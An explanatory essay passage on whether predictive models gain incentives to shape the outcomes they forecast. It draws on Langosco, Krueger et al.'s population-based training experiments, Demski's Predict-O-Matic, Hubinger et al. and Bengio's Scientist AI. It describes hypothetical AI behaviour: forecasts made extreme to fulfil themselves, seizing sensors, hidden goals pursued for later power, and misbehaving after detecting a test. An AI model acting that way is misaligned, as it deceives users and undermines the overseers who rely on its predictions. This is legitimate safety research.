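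Suppose two programs have learned from ten years of the petrol station's records, from a time when nobody published forecasts. The first estimates how likely the station is to run dry and announces that estimate. The second makes the same estimate, then works out which announcement would score best, allowing for how drivers would respond. Because drivers in the records had no forecast to respond to, the best announcement was always the estimate itself. The two programs therefore made identical predictions in training and cannot be told apart by their scores. On the first day that drivers can read the forecast, the first program announces 30 per cent and the second announces either 0 or 100 per cent.

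### What fixed data reward

The standard training method, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the penalty, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Let *m* be the forecast that drivers read while somebody recorded the outcomes, and *p* the forecast that training is now adjusting. With the quadratic score, the expected penalty on those records is

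$$\big(p-f(m)\big)^2+f(m)\big(1-f(m)\big),\qquad f(m)=0.2+0.6m.$$

If *m* was 0.7, the station ran dry on 62 per cent of days. Only the first term depends on *p*, so training that starts from 0.7 lowers the forecast towards 0.62. If the calculation allowed for the drivers' response to *p*, training would raise the forecast towards 1. Ordinary training lowers it because changing *p* cannot alter outcomes that have already been recorded.

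Training also doesn't reward a language model for favouring words that make later text easier to predict, because the model learns from recorded text, which its predictions can't change. Suppose that at some point half the texts continue with a word that begins a stock phrase, and half with a word that begins a list of ten coin tosses. The rest of the phrase is fully predictable, while the tosses carry 10 bits of surprise. A model that gives each word its true probability of one half has an average penalty of 1 bit for that word and 5 bits for what follows. If it gives the stock phrase 90 per cent instead, the average penalty for the word rises to 1.74 bits, and the penalty for what follows stays at 5. Training therefore pushes the model back towards one half.

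The result is different if the model writes the text itself and engineers reward it for keeping the total surprise of its own words low. A model that starts each continuation half the time still averages 6 bits in total. One that starts the stock phrase 90 per cent of the time averages 1.47 bits, with 0.47 for the choice of word and 1 for what follows. The reward now favours words that make later words easier to predict. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system's actions affect its later inputs and its reward can depend on the whole sequence.

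*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that even training on fixed data does not settle whether a model will take into account its predictions' influence on events. The model's own predictions never influenced its training records, so it had no incentive to account for such influence. It had no incentive to ignore it either, because the records contain no case in which its prediction should have influenced events but did not. What the model does once people act on its predictions therefore depends on how it generalises.

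### Does a general predictor become a planner?

Langosco expects it to generalise badly. The online essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* uses "consequentialist" for a system that pursues its objective by considering a wide range of actions, without ignoring any route to it. The essay starts with a model that predicts a camera's images. The most accurate model would take control of the camera and feed it a blank image forever, much as Ring and Orseau's agent would use a delusion box.

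Langosco argues that a predictor may act on the world to improve its accuracy even if it was trained on a fixed dataset, which never rewards seizing a camera. In this argument, a predictor good enough to worry about must be very general. Long before it could affect the camera, it would be making thousands of decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to do first and when to stop. Training would have shaped all of these decisions to serve accuracy. When the predictor later becomes able to influence the world, the natural way for it to generalise is to use that ability for accuracy too. Langosco presents this as a default expectation, with much less certainty than a theorem would have.

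A commenter objects that the gradient does not pass through the predictor's effect on the world. The two petrol station calculations above differ on this point. If part of the model sacrificed a little accuracy now to make later predictions easier, training would penalise the lost accuracy without rewarding the later gain, and so would weaken that part. Langosco accepts this description of training but replies that the argument never assumed otherwise, because a model that understood its situation could work out how to influence events without practice. Until it did, it would predict as accurately as a harmless model.

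The commenter replies that the same argument applies to a model that predicts perfectly in training and afterwards displays a picture of a paperclip. A perfect training record is compatible with any later behaviour, so Langosco needs a reason to expect the planner's behaviour in particular. The commenter also doubts that training could gradually produce such a planner, because early versions would sometimes mistake training for deployment and distort a prediction to influence events, and training would penalise them for it.

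Langosco's reason is that planning helps with prediction and displaying paperclips does not. But a system can plan its own calculations without planning to change the world. A chess program selects which lines of play to examine more deeply, but its search covers only moves on the board, so it never evaluates ways to distract its opponent. This comparison is less reassuring for a predictor whose model of the world includes people, computers and the predictor itself. Such a system would already have the knowledge to plan its influence, though it would still need a way to use that knowledge to choose its outputs.

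The two also disagree about where repeated training leads. The commenter suggests that it favours a low value, not of the penalty itself, but of the difference between the predictor's penalty and the lowest penalty that any predictor could have had on the same data:

$$R(p)=L\big(p,f(p)\big)-\min_q L\big(q,f(p)\big).$$

In the petrol station example, this difference is the previous section's penalty for falsehood, which is zero only for the true forecast. Langosco objects that a predictor could also bring the difference to zero by filling its own input with random noise, since no rival could predict the noise any better. The commenter replies that training would not converge on this strategy. As long as any pattern remained in the input, each update would make the predictor better at predicting it, without rewarding the predictor for removing it.

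That reply is sound for a single predictor that gradient descent fits to recorded data, but it does not cover cases where a company runs several predictors, lets each affect its own users, and keeps the ones that did best.

### Selection among predictors that affect their data

Suppose a company forecasts shortages in three similar towns. Its program in the first town always announces a probability of 0.5, the second 0.7 and the third 1. Their average penalties are 0.25, 0.242 and 0.20. If the company repeatedly refits each town's forecast to the outcomes there, all three end at the true forecast of 0.5, as the previous section explained. If it instead copies the program with the lowest penalty to the other towns, all three end up announcing 1. None of the programs contains any information about drivers reading its forecasts. The company's comparison rewards the influence because each program's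 score includes the effect of its own announcements.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. For example, a news service that predicts what its readers will click can become more accurate by learning their tastes or by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. The incentive to drive readers away is "hidden" from a learner that behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

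In one test, a learner guesses two random numbers in every round, and its penalty is the squared error of each guess. Both numbers average 0, so the best guess in any single round is 0 for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 for both gives an average penalty of 2 per round. Always guessing slightly more than 0.5 for the first number and 0 for the second gives an average penalty of about 1.25 in the long run, even though the first guess is worse in any single round.

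Learners trained by gradient descent alone passed the test and almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for choosing settings such as the size of each update. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, varying the copies' settings at random. They still measured performance by squared error. With large populations, many learners guessed more than 0.5. Failures were more common with larger populations and with more frequent replacements.

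The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In every round, defecting raises an agent's reward by half a point but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. The agents were supposed to maximise only their present reward, so they should have defected. They did so after gradient-based training alone, but often cooperated after population-based training. Each agent was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not plan. The cooperation came from how population-based training chose which agents to copy.

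Krueger and colleagues identified two ways this can happen. In one, the outer process measures success over a longer period than the learner does. When they replaced population-based training with a method that trained the agents on their total reward over several rounds, the agents again cooperated, but not when the total covered only one round.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared the agents after every round, so cooperation must have another cause. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which tends to put it in the better row of the table. A method that compares agents by their latest reward can therefore favour cooperators.

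To test the second explanation separately, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which here keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. The method did not compare learners or count rewards from later rounds. In 10 of 30 runs the agent still cooperated most of the time, with average rewards of about −0.07 for both actions. In the other runs it learned to defect, with averages of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. But to get any cooperation, the researchers had to give the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without this help, it always learned to defect.

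A remedy called context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so any sacrifice it makes benefits the next learner to arrive. This reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training in both tests and removed it entirely from the Q-learning runs. But with only ten learners and a comparison after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

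Context swapping did not work in a more elaborate simulation of a news service, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. When the service recommended an article, the user became more interested in its topic, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Usually only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Part of the change was due to the simulation's design, since it also occurred without population-based training. When learners of equal accuracy are compared, which is fairer, those from population-based training had caused less change than the others below 60 per cent accuracy and more change above it.

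These are small artificial environments, and the simulation's results held only for some settings, such as when the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests. They still answer one part of Langosco's dispute by showing that a training process can reward influence even when no gradient passes through the world and no learner understands what it is doing. A business makes a similar comparison when it tries versions of a recommender on separate groups of customers and keeps the most accurate one.

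### The Predict-O-Matic

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski considers whether similar competition could arise inside a single predictor. In the story, people connected with a powerful forecasting machine argue about what it will do. An intern worries that its answers will shape events and that it will have to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers towards what has happened, so it may cycle through answers without finding a self-fulfilling one. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders profit by correcting the current forecast.

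The market creates a different incentive from the ones in the dark room or at the petrol station. Suppose it pays traders by how much they improve the log score, and it gives a warehouse a 1 per cent chance of burning down. A trader who raises the forecast to 99 per cent and then sets the fire earns 6.6 bits. If the forecast had already been 99 per cent, setting the fire would earn almost nothing. The trader therefore gains most from causing events that nobody else expects, which makes the world harder for the others to predict.

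A predictor made of many competing parts might have the same problem if training gives more influence to the parts that predicted what the others missed. A part would also need to be able to affect events through the machine's answers and keep its influence long enough to benefit. Demski's story does not establish that training produces such parts, and it leaves the characters' disagreement unresolved.

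A predictor can also move towards a self-fulfilling forecast even if it does not model its own influence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor whose model of the world contains another predictor, which in turn simulates another. In the petrol station example, if the innermost predictor announces 0 per cent, the next announces 20 per cent, the one after that 32 per cent, and so on towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 50 per cent, just as in repeated retraining. Because each predictor only estimates what will happen, this process finds a forecast that comes true, which may not be the one with the best score.

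### Three pictures of a language model

It is hard to tell which of these accounts fits a language model, because its accuracy at predicting words is little evidence of how it arrives at its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues list several possibilities, including an agent that tries to maximise its accuracy over the long run and an agent with some other goal that predicts well only so that it can gain power later. They think the most hopeful possibility is a short-sighted predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never sacrifices accuracy on one to make later ones easier.

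Hubinger and colleagues argue for this picture mainly on the grounds of simplicity. Any very capable language model needs a detailed model of the world, and once it has one, the goal of predicting the next word takes very little extra information to specify. Training is therefore less likely to produce a simpler substitute than it would be if the goal were something complicated, such as satisfying human preferences. But the model also needs a rule for what counts as an observation, such as "whatever appeared on these websites between 2015 and 2022", and they admit that this rule could make the goal less simple than it looks. They have no direct evidence of what happens inside the networks.

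Short-sightedness also removes only one of the two incentives. A short-sighted predictor would not give a bad forecast today to get easier questions tomorrow, but it might still choose a forecast because announcing that forecast would make it come true. To prevent this, the predictor would have to ignore the effect of its prediction on the outcome, a property that Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. They doubt that anyone knows how to train for it reliably, partly because a prediction can affect its outcome in many ways, including through other AI systems that anticipate the prediction.

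A second, broader view, called "goal agnosticism", holds that a model trained to predict text has preferences only about which output should follow which input, and none about the world. The argument relies on the variety of the training data. A model that learns from both ordinary chess games and games in which each player tries to lose must predict good moves in the first kind and bad moves in the second. If a goal of winning affected all its predictions, it would do badly on the second kind, and training would remove the goal. Because the training text comes from millions of writers who want different things, hardly any goal could improve the predictions in every context.

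This argument is a good reason to doubt that training for prediction alone would give a model one fixed goal, and it is consistent with how easily the same model can imitate very different people. But it applies to the situations in the training data. It gives less assurance about situations unlike those, or about a model trained further by reinforcement learning to succeed at long tasks. A model without goals of its own can also write as a character who has them, and if the model controls a computer, that character's plans may have real effects.

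The third picture, which appeared in 2026, starts from this last case. It treats a deployed model as a system that acts to minimise its own prediction error, much as Friston's thirsty person drinks because she predicts that she is drinking. On this view, an action is a prediction that is more likely to come true because the system makes it. For example, when a model with access to a computer predicts that the assistant will now delete a file, it outputs the command that deletes it. Supporters of this picture cite tests in which a model identifies the situation as artificial and misbehaves anyway, apparently because it predicts misbehaviour in that kind of scene.

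We would expect the same behaviour from a model that simply continues a text in the most likely way, so it does not show that the model is trying to reduce any error. Writing "delete" caused the deletion that the word predicted, but the model may have chosen it only because assistants in similar texts delete files. A test for pursuit would have to offer a model two outputs that fit the context equally well, only one of which made later observations easier to predict, and check whether the model preferred that one. If the preference grew stronger the more that output improved later predictions, it would be hard to explain as imitation.

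### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would rather design a system without such preferences than look for them after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a system called Scientist AI, in which one part generates theories that could explain the observations and another uses them to answer questions. Both parts are supposed to represent their uncertainty, so the answers should average over the theories that fit the data, as a Bayes mixture does. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

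The separation changes what training aims at. For a given set of theories, weighted by how well they explain the data, a question such as "Will this bridge carry a 40-tonne lorry?" has one correct probability. If theories with 80 per cent of the weight imply that it will and the rest imply that it will not, the answer is 80 per cent, whether or not someone closes the bridge after reading it. A system trained towards that number is not rewarded for making its answer come true. The safeguards described earlier, in which the system answers as if nobody would read the answer and a second copy checks for harm, serve the same purpose.

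However, this is the ideal result of training, which a real network would only approximate. Langosco's question about how a very general predictor behaves outside its training data applies here too. The design also does not prevent people from turning the oracle's answers into actions. As another commenter on *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* points out, somebody could list the available actions, ask the oracle how well each would serve some goal, and always carry out the best one. The oracle and its users would then together behave like an agent that maximises that goal, even if the oracle itself did not pursue it.
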